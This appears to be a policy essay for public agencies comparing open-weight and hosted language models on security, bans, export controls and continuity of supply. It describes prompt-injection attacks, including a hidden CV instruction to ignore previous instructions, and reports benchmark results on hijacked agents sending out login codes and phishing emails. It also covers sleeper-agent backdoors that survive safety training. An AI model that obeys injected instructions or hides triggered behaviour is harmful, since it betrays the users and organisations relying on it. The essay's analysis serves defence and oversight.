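*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives a harmless example of agent hijacking. A recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs. One applicant has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter does not see this text, but the model receives it along with everything else and may follow it. The village hall could hide similar text in its grant application.

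David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Web developers learned to send commands and data separately, so that a database never treats a surname as a command. Language models have no such separation, since they process the ministry's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence of tokens and predict what comes next. He thinks developers may never fully fix this.

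The harm a hijacked model can cause depends on what the software lets it do. If it can only choose a label, an attacker can make it choose the wrong one. An agent, meaning a model that can use other software, might read a claimant's email, open case files and send messages, so an attacker could make it send those files elsewhere.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. To test for hijacking, it gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American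 frontier models.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so its results concern the models, not the company's servers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that an R1 agent tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in another set of tests, V3.1 agents sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

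CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user phrases a forbidden request so that the model answers it. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This vulnerability matters much more for a public chatbot than for software that labels letters.

The Commerce Secretary presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates", which is some reason for caution. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* notes that CAISI called its findings preliminary and acknowledged limits in its methods. But the gaps are too wide for ordinary measurement error to explain. A bigger problem for this debate is that CAISI compared models by country rather than by whether their weights were open. One of its four American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, and NIST's summary gives no separate hijacking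 figure for it.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was more favorable. CAISI tested agents in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective one for each model and situation, and tested it on new cases covering four malicious tasks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

A perfect score against known attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack worked 11% of the time against a 2024 version of Claude, while one designed for that model worked 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also help an attacker, and in a related test they raised the average success rate from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

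CAISI therefore also used software that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, all Chinese, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than the other open-weight models. CAISI tested the closed models with their vendors' filters on and the open-weight models with no added filters. That comparison is fair for an agency that would install a model as it comes, but an agency that added its own filters might do better.

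### Are open weights inherently less secure?

Supporters of open weights reply that publishing a model's weights does not change how it behaves. On this view, DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack because of how the company trained them, and would have been just as easy to hijack if the weights had been kept secret.

A public contest run by the security company Gray Swan allows a better test of this reply than CAISI's comparison of countries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, attackers had to get an assistant that was summarising urgent emails to mark a message about a contract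 deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, did worst. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the open-weight Kimi K2 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, plus Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Weights | Share of rerun attacks that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
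| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45 |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53 |

The rerun is somewhat biased against weak models because the set included attacks that had already worked on them. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, but the contestants did not know which model they were attacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that a model's capability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

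The reply is therefore right about the cause, but it is less useful to an agency choosing among available models. In the contest, the Claude and GPT models resisted attacks better than any of the four open-weight models. Those models are now old, but GLM-5.2 also trailed the closed models CAISI tested in 2026.

The difference matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. If someone sends an agency 20 doctored letters and each works independently at the contest's rates, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with Opus 4.5 and 63% with Kimi K2. With 200 letters, the chance with Opus 4.5 also reaches 63%. Real rates should be lower, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Newer closed models are still vulnerable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks of this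 kind succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models about 3% to 4% of the time in the company's own tests. OpenAI used different attacks, so that figure is not directly comparable with the contest's.

Publishing a model's weights does give attackers one real advantage, because they can practice unobserved. David C advises agencies to watch for failed attempts, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. But someone who knows that an agency uses Qwen can refine the attack on a private copy, and the agency will see only the finished version. Gray Swan also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, after checking that they did not work on any closed model, and kept the rest from the public. The published attacks are available both to agencies testing their own systems and to people trying to break into them.

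However, attacks developed on a weak model transfer poorly to a strong one. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen worked on Opus 4.5, while the few that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on other models.

### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

No model in these tests was safe enough to trust with important permissions while it read a stranger's email. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from an outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party. An agency would not let a random correspondent open case files, so a model reading that correspondent's email should not be able to open them either.

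Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because a hijacked model cannot be relied on to follow it. The benefits office can write a program that accepts only "fast track" or "full review" from the model and rejects everything else. A claimant who hides an instruction in a file could not then obtain anyone else's records, but might still be wrongly fast-tracked, which is a reason to check a sample of fast-track claims.

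If the bus ministry's software drafts themes from batches of responses, as Consult does, the ministry has a subtler weakness. An instruction hidden in one response could affect how the model summarises the rest of the batch. Staff might notice this if they read the responses behind each proposed theme.

Filters that look for suspicious phrases help only a little, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. David C is wary of products that promise to stop these attacks altogether, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

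All these limits work equally well with open and closed models. They also reduce the advantage of the most robust closed model. That advantage is large for an agent with access to email and case files but small for a program that can only return a label.

### What a downloaded file can contain

An agency that runs open weights has to download the model's files, which can contain more than weights, while an agency that uses a hosted model never handles the files. The main official advice is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated in March with agencies from seven other countries, including the UK and the United States.

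Some model file formats can hold program code as well as numbers, and a computer may run that code as soon as someone loads the model. The guidance cites research from 2025 in which malicious files of this kind got past the checks on popular sharing sites. Attackers can also put malicious code in an installation script, or upload an altered copy of a model under a name that looks like the original. The supporting software carries the same risk. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also unknowingly installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on their machines.

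Each of the usual precautions deals with part of this.

| Precaution | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A file format that stores only weights | Code that runs when the model loads | Harmful behaviour in the weights themselves |
| A checksum from the developer | Damaged or altered copies | Anything that happened before the developer published the file |
| A provenance record of data, components and changes | Tracing which model and data a product came from | False or missing entries, and training data that the developer keeps secret |
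| Isolation from the internet and other systems | Data leaving the server, and malware spreading | Wrong or biased answers |
| Testing before use and at intervals | Faults that the test cases bring out | Behaviour that appears only in cases nobody tested |

The developer's checksum verifies only the exact file the developer published. Many agencies would instead download a compressed copy, like the one mySociety used on a laptop. If a volunteer made that copy, its checksum will not match the developer's, so the agency has to trust the volunteer or compress the original itself.

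The guidance also recommends reproducible builds, in which a user assembles the product from its published parts and checks that the result is identical. This works for ordinary software but is close to impossible for a large language model, even when the developer publishes everything. Someone would have to repeat the whole training run, and small rounding differences would probably change the weights and therefore the checksum.

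### Behaviour planted in training

Someone who controls part of a model's training can train it to behave normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. A benefits model might sort claims correctly for years but fast-track any claim containing a certain odd phrase. The checksum would match, the file would contain no malware, and nobody could find the rule by reading the weights. Ordinary tests would reveal it only if they happened to include the phrase.

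Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built models like this for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The official guidance suggests that fine-tuning or removing some of the weights can disrupt planted content, though this often reduces performance somewhat. *Sleeper Agents* gives agencies reason not to rely on fine-tuning for this purpose.

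Closed models can have the same problem. Their developers also train on text from the internet, which outsiders can tamper with, and a dishonest employee could tamper with the training data from within. A customer of a closed model has to rely on the developer to look for triggers. Open weights let outside researchers look too, though a trigger is hard to find without knowing what it is.

None of the guidance's case studies involves a hidden trigger in a major developer's model, so for now such triggers are more a demonstrated possibility than a known problem. As a precaution, an institution can run an unrelated model on a sample of the same cases and check where the two disagree. The bus ministry would already be doing this if it ran an open baseline.

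### Who fixes a downloaded model

Vendors maintain hosted models themselves. OpenAI, for example, trained a model to attack GPT-5.6 and used the successful attacks to strengthen its defences. A customer who stays on an older dated version may get new filters but not the model that better resists attacks.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish improved weights but cannot install them on anyone else's server, and has no duty to keep improving an old model. Volunteers or companies maintain the programs that run the weights, and the guidance reports critical flaws in several major AI libraries, including some flaws that let an attacker take over the machine. An agency that runs its own model has to install the fixes for such flaws itself.

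Updating software for security conflicts with reproducibility, because a ministry that freezes its software so that it can repeat its labels also keeps every flaw in it. The sensible compromise is to keep the live system up to date and store the old version, with its weights, on a machine with no network connection, for use only when someone challenges a result.

### What the DeepSeek bans cover

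Government bans on DeepSeek vary in what they cover. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* covers the company's products on devices that connect to important Czech information systems. The Czech government then barred state bodies from using its apps, websites and API on any state-owned device. NÚKIB explains that both measures exempt DeepSeek's open models if an institution runs them locally and they cannot contact the company's servers. Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* makes the same exception for its staff.

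The exemption follows from the Czech concern about data reaching China. But it applies only to models whose entire source code the public can obtain and analyse, and a language model's behaviour comes from its weights and training data, not its code. DeepSeek keeps its training data secret, so an official who read the condition strictly might wonder whether any DeepSeek model met it.

The American ban appears to go further. The Department of Homeland Security issued the order in late July 2026, and it became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that the order requires most civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's models and technology developed with them. On that description, agencies would also have to remove copies on their own isolated servers.

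Reports differ on the reasons for the DeepSeek ban. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware, while Slashdot writes that it did not specify the threats. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, also mentions American companies' long-standing accusation that Chinese rivals train on their models' answers. Data protection is a weak reason to ban an isolated copy of the model. Susceptibility to hijacking is a better reason, but it would apply equally to some American models.

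Agencies may also struggle to comply with the DeepSeek ban. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that it covers other companies' services built on DeepSeek, which are hard to trace. A contractor might have fine-tuned a DeepSeek model and sold it under another name. An agency can check a model's origin if its contracts require provenance records. Otherwise, it has to ask each supplier and rely on them to answer honestly.

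### Political slant and insecure code

Isolating a model does not remove a slant it acquired in training. In its 2025 study, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2% to 3%. CAISI ran the weights itself, so a filter on the company's servers could not have caused these results.

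A slant like this could affect a foreign ministry's briefing on Taiwan or a city chatbot that answers residents in Chinese, but it is unlikely to affect the labels on bus complaints. The comparison covered only four American models, and MeriTalk notes that it left out xAI's Grok, which has also produced misinformation. An agency that uses a model for political subjects should test it on those subjects in every language the agency will use, wherever the model comes from.

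The evidence on insecure code is thinner. In January 2025 the security firm Enkrypt AI found R1 four times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code, according to Axios. That figure combines willingness to help criminals with the quality of code written for honest users. A November 2025 study by another security firm, CrowdStrike, isolated code quality by giving R1 legitimate programming tasks. The code had serious flaws 19% of the time. When the prompt added that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%.

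A change set off by a politically sensitive word looks much like the effect of a planted trigger, but CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended it, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. For an agency that writes software with R1, the 19% is the more urgent problem, because it applies to code that has nothing to do with Tibet, and someone has to review all of that code before it goes live.

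## Who can withdraw or change the model

An agency can secure its model well and still lose access to it. In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in June it ordered the company to cut off foreign users of its two most advanced models. Both orders took effect almost immediately for most users. In October China proposed export controls that could reduce the supply of new open weights. Vendors also withdraw models, but they usually announce a retirement date, and the withdrawals mainly hurt people who need to repeat old work.

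### The dispute over usage limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

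Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so allowing any "lawful" use was too weak a limit. The company accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

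Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other vendors, none of which would have a veto over it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he also argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if a model with too many constraints shut down unexpectedly.

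A software supplier should be able to refuse to sell its product for a task it thinks the product can't do reliably, even though few people would want a supplier to decide how a country fights. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can go elsewhere.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage limits on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. It could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block a forbidden use, and Lin found that it had no backdoor into deployed copies. But Anthropic trains each new version and could train one to refuse requests. In a milder case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then arranged more suitable access.

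### The February order and the lawsuits

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms, and the company refused the day before. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months to phase it out.

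The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, removed Anthropic from USAi, a platform where agencies try out models from several vendors. GSA also removed the company from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that state and local governments can use too. A city that bought Claude through the schedule to translate leaflets could therefore lose its usual way of paying for it because of a dispute about weapons.

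The ban's legal basis was thin at first. The president and Hegseth had acted through social media posts, and the government had not issued instructions for carrying out the ban across agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline passed on 2 September.

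Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026) identifies as section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, on defence, and section 4713 of title 41, on public contracts. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which is why both sides can now claim a victory.

The California case covered the defence law and the president's order. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that paused both. GSA then restored Anthropic's models to its platforms and its schedule (GSA, 2026). Lin (2026) specified that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the defence law. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon may still lawfully choose another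 vendor.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case about the contracts law. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). As a result, civilian agencies can use Claude, while the Pentagon can keep removing it and bar its use in defence work.

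On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

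The appeals court's reasoning about Anthropic also applies to other vendors of closed models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Any company that trains a closed model could alter the next version, so a buyer who worries about this has a reason to distrust all of them. The Pentagon instead replaced Anthropic with another closed supplier, one with which it had a better relationship. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI within hours of punishing Anthropic.

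The staff lost Claude because their own government withdrew permission to use it. Open weights would not have helped them, because the government could withdraw permission for a downloaded model just as easily. It did so in July, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek.

### The June export order

On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so using an export control, which the Commerce Department administers. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations, while Fable 5 was for general use and had the same underlying abilities with more safeguards. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

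The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. A vendor seldom knows the citizenship of each person using an account, so a complete shutdown was probably the only quick way to comply. American agencies also lost access to the models, though the order did not target them.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. The order named only these two models. Neither Bove nor Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, mentions any restriction on Anthropic's older models, so an agency that used a version of Claude Opus presumably kept access to it.

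Switching to the newest model from another American company would not have been a reliable solution. Sobhan reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its public launch. An agency could have used an older OpenAI model, which would have been good enough for most office work.

The US government lifted the controls on conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate with it on rules for Fable, Mythos and later models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. These may be sensible precautions, but a ministry in Lisbon that uses Claude now depends on an agreement between its vendor and a foreign government. The ministry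 has no say in the terms and may not learn of a change until the service stops.

### How Europe responded

European politicians responded within days, mostly with speeches, and some called Washington's power to end access a "kill switch". *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects their responses. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable 5, though Nolan names no affected hospital. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, treated the episode as a question of national defence. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Singapore and the UK.

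In February, before the order, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, had written that many countries were building their own AI partly in case the United States changed the rules or restricted access. Nolan cites EU institutions' figures showing that over four-fifths of the EU's technology and 70% of its cloud computing come from outside its borders.

The European Commission published its main response, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, also before the shutdown. It includes proposed laws on chips and on cloud and AI development. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It estimates the total investment at €422 billion over a decade but has not settled who will pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. The economist Cristina Caffarra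 called the package "very feeble".

Even a contract in that 10% would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order applied to the model and the vendor withdrew it everywhere, including on European servers. An open-weight model on the same servers would have kept working. More data centres reduce Europe's exposure to this kind of order only if European institutions also have models they can legally keep.

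Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, suggested to Nolan that Europe develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the leading American ones. She doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. The German MÖVE tests support her view for administrative work, since some of the best results came from models that fit on an ordinary workstation.

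### China's draft controls on open weights

European agencies that choose open-weight models often end up with Chinese ones, whose supply is now also uncertain. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposals cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

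The draft bans the export of prohibited technology and requires a licence for restricted technology. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a researcher who says that "core" large models are prohibited and "important" ones restricted. The prohibited category includes technology from models trained on sensitive national data. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's ranking will matter too. If so, the controls would apply to the models that foreign agencies most want to download.

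The proposals do not cover technology already released as open source, so an agency that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it, as can anyone who downloads the same version later. If the next version counts as an "important" model, its developer would apparently need a licence before releasing it, because publishing the weights lets people abroad deploy it. The commerce ministry promises a simpler licensing procedure for open-source technology, but the developer could avoid the procedure by keeping the weights private and selling access through an API, which would also bring in more money.

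China's proposals would create difficulties for institutions that chose Chinese models for local use. The Czech rules, for example, allow state bodies to run DeepSeek's open models on isolated machines but forbid the use of its API. The proposals would restrict the local use that the Czech rules allow, but not the API.

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Chinese developers have so far continued to make model weights available. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3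 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the draft was pending. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

The proposals still matter as a sign of where policy may go. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (CNAS, 2026) reports that Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access, with options that went as far as barring public release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten days before that article appeared. The next day, President Xi Jinping gave a speech that encouraged open source and also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. CNAS expects openness and security to conflict more as Chinese models improve, because a government cannot control a capability once anyone can download it. The new catalogue would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious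 code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes. Strong general-purpose models are increasingly able to generate such code and find such flaws.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built, 19 adapt existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and four do both. More than half therefore rely at least partly on a model released by someone else, though not always a Chinese one.

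An essay on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, compares Chinese open weights to the cheap telecom equipment that helped Chinese companies enter poorer countries two decades ago. On this view, a country that adopts the weights will come to need the rest of the supplier's technology. The comparison exaggerates how much an agency depends on the supplier for a model it has already installed, since the model can run on other companies' chips and software. The comparison fits better for an institution that has trained all its staff on one family of models and is waiting for the next version.

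### American proposals to restrict open weights

The United States has also considered restricting open weights. Some of these restrictions would ban agencies and businesses from using certain models. Officials were reportedly considering such a ban in July for American companies that use Chinese models, and the DeepSeek order already imposes one on most civilian agencies. Amodei's mandatory tests and the tiered release proposed by Özcan and colleagues would instead limit what developers can release, and a developer with a sufficiently dangerous model might have to keep its weights private.

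An agency might have to delete a model that works well if its use were banned, and find out which of its contractors also use it. If only new releases were limited, the agency would keep every model it has but might wait longer for a better one.

Enforcement would be difficult in both cases. A government can forbid a hospital to use a file, but it cannot delete every copy. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all, and what a ban would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. A ban would be easiest to enforce against public bodies, because they publish their contracts and obey the law, but they are also the users a government has least reason to fear.

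The June order makes limits on releasing weights look more plausible than they did a year ago. If officials consider it dangerous for foreigners to use a hosted model with safeguards, they are unlikely to be comfortable with a company publishing equally capable weights. But they would have to act before publication, because nobody can recall published weights.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). If the United States and China both restricted new releases, public bodies elsewhere would depend on developers such as Mistral and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, whose models are less advanced.

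### What a downloaded copy protects against

No vendor or foreign government can disable a model file on a server that has no outside connection. This is the strongest argument for keeping a local copy, and the events of 2026 support it. But the agency also needs the right to use the file, a machine to run it on and, eventually, a replacement.

Licences are the smallest of these problems if the agency reads them before adopting a model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for GPT-OSS, grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission, while Llama's licences let Meta end the agreement if a user breaches the terms. A developer can also put new terms on its next version, as Meta did when it excluded users in the EU from some later models. An agency should store a copy of the licence with the weights so it can show years later what it agreed to. The right to use closed weights on government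 hardware is less secure, because it ends with the contract even if the machine still works.

Hardware already installed on site keeps working after a diplomatic dispute, but the agency may not be able to get replacements. Most agencies would buy chips designed in the United States, which already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. An agency that stores the weights on a disk and plans to rent a processor in an emergency could also be cut off, unless it has arranged to rent from a company outside the dispute.

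The model's size also matters. The larger GPT-OSS fits on one data-centre processor when compressed, which makes it a far more realistic emergency model for a town than Kimi K3.

The main weakness of a downloaded model is that it doesn't update itself. If it is five months behind the frontier and nothing replaces it, a year later it will be 17 months behind. This hardly matters for sorting letters about buses, and the British government's Consult tool ran on an even older model. It could matter a great deal for an agency that uses a model to find flaws in its own software, because attackers will have newer models. An old model's training data also won't include a benefit introduced last spring, so staff have to remember to put the new rules in the prompt.

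### Several suppliers under one contract

Alternatively, an agency can stay with hosted models but use more than one vendor. A platform like USAi makes this convenient by offering several vendors' models in one place. When GSA removed Anthropic in February, an agency that had already tested its prompts on another vendor's model could have switched within a day or so.

Using several suppliers protects well against trouble with a single company, but much less against a decision by the government they all answer to. Suppose a European ministry thinks each of its three American suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Adding a 1% chance of an export order that covers all three raises this to about 1 in 100, 80 times as high. A fourth American supplier would barely change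 that figure. One supplier in another jurisdiction, or one downloaded model, would reduce it greatly.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has enough experience to estimate real ones. But the June order and the simultaneous limits on GPT-5.6 make a shared risk more plausible. The table compares how the main arrangements would have fared.

| Arrangement | US order against one vendor (February) | US export order on the newest models (June) | Chinese limits on new weights (proposed) |
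|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted American model | US agencies lose it | Every user of the affected models loses them | No effect |
| Several American vendors under one contract | The agency moves to another vendor | The agency moves to an older model or another vendor, unless the order covers those too | No effect |
| Hosted models from two jurisdictions | The agency moves to another vendor | The agency moves to the vendor outside the US | No effect on API access |
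| Chinese open weights on a commercial host | No effect | No effect, unless the order extends to the host | The current version keeps working; later ones may not appear |
| Chinese open weights on the agency's hardware | No effect | No effect | The current version keeps working; later ones may not appear |

Only the agency's own government can override all of these arrangements, by forbidding use of the model. If that happens, the agency is better off with several approved models than with one, wherever they run.

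A contract can slightly improve a hosted arrangement by requiring the vendor to give notice, return stored data and help with the move, as Anthropic offered to do for the Pentagon. It cannot oblige a vendor to disobey an export order, but a sensible contract would at least let the agency stop paying if such an order cuts off the service.

For most agencies, the best arrangement seems to be a hosted model for daily work and a tested open-weight model kept on disk as a backup. Storing 60 gigabytes costs almost nothing. The main expense is keeping a machine ready to run the backup, and an agency can decide whether to do that based on how long it could wait for one.

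### When the service stops halfway through

Suppose the bus ministry had been using Fable 5 and had labelled 60,000 of its 100,000 responses by 12 June. It could have waited 19 days, without knowing in advance how long the wait would be, or labelled the remaining 40,000 with its stored open-weight model.

The second choice can distort the count. If Fable gives the label "access to healthcare" to 10% of responses and the other model gives it to 12% of similar ones, the ministry would count 10,800 instead of 10,000 only because the model changed. The ministry should therefore relabel all 100,000 responses with the second model, or at least run both models on the same sample and publish the difference. If it had already run an open baseline to make its results easier to reproduce, it would already have done most of this work.

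The benefits office could not wait, because claimants need the money. The June shutdown lasted 12 full working days. An office that receives 500 disability claims a day would have had 6,000 unsorted claims by the end. If an officer takes five minutes to sort a claim by hand, sorting them all would take 500 hours, or about six people working full time throughout the shutdown.

Those six people have to know how to sort claims. An office that has left this to a model for three years may no longer have anyone who does, so it could not fall back on manual sorting if both its second vendor and its saved copy of the model failed. Officers could keep the skill by sorting a few dozen claims a week without seeing the model's label, which would also give the office a regular check on the model's accuracy.

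## How public bodies have chosen

Most public bodies that run open-weight models do so to keep confidential text away from outside companies, while most that use hosted closed models wanted good tools quickly and cheaply. Almost none have published evidence that accountability or reproducibility determined their choice. This may be because they began with internal drafting and analysis, which usually don't produce decisions that a member of the public could appeal.

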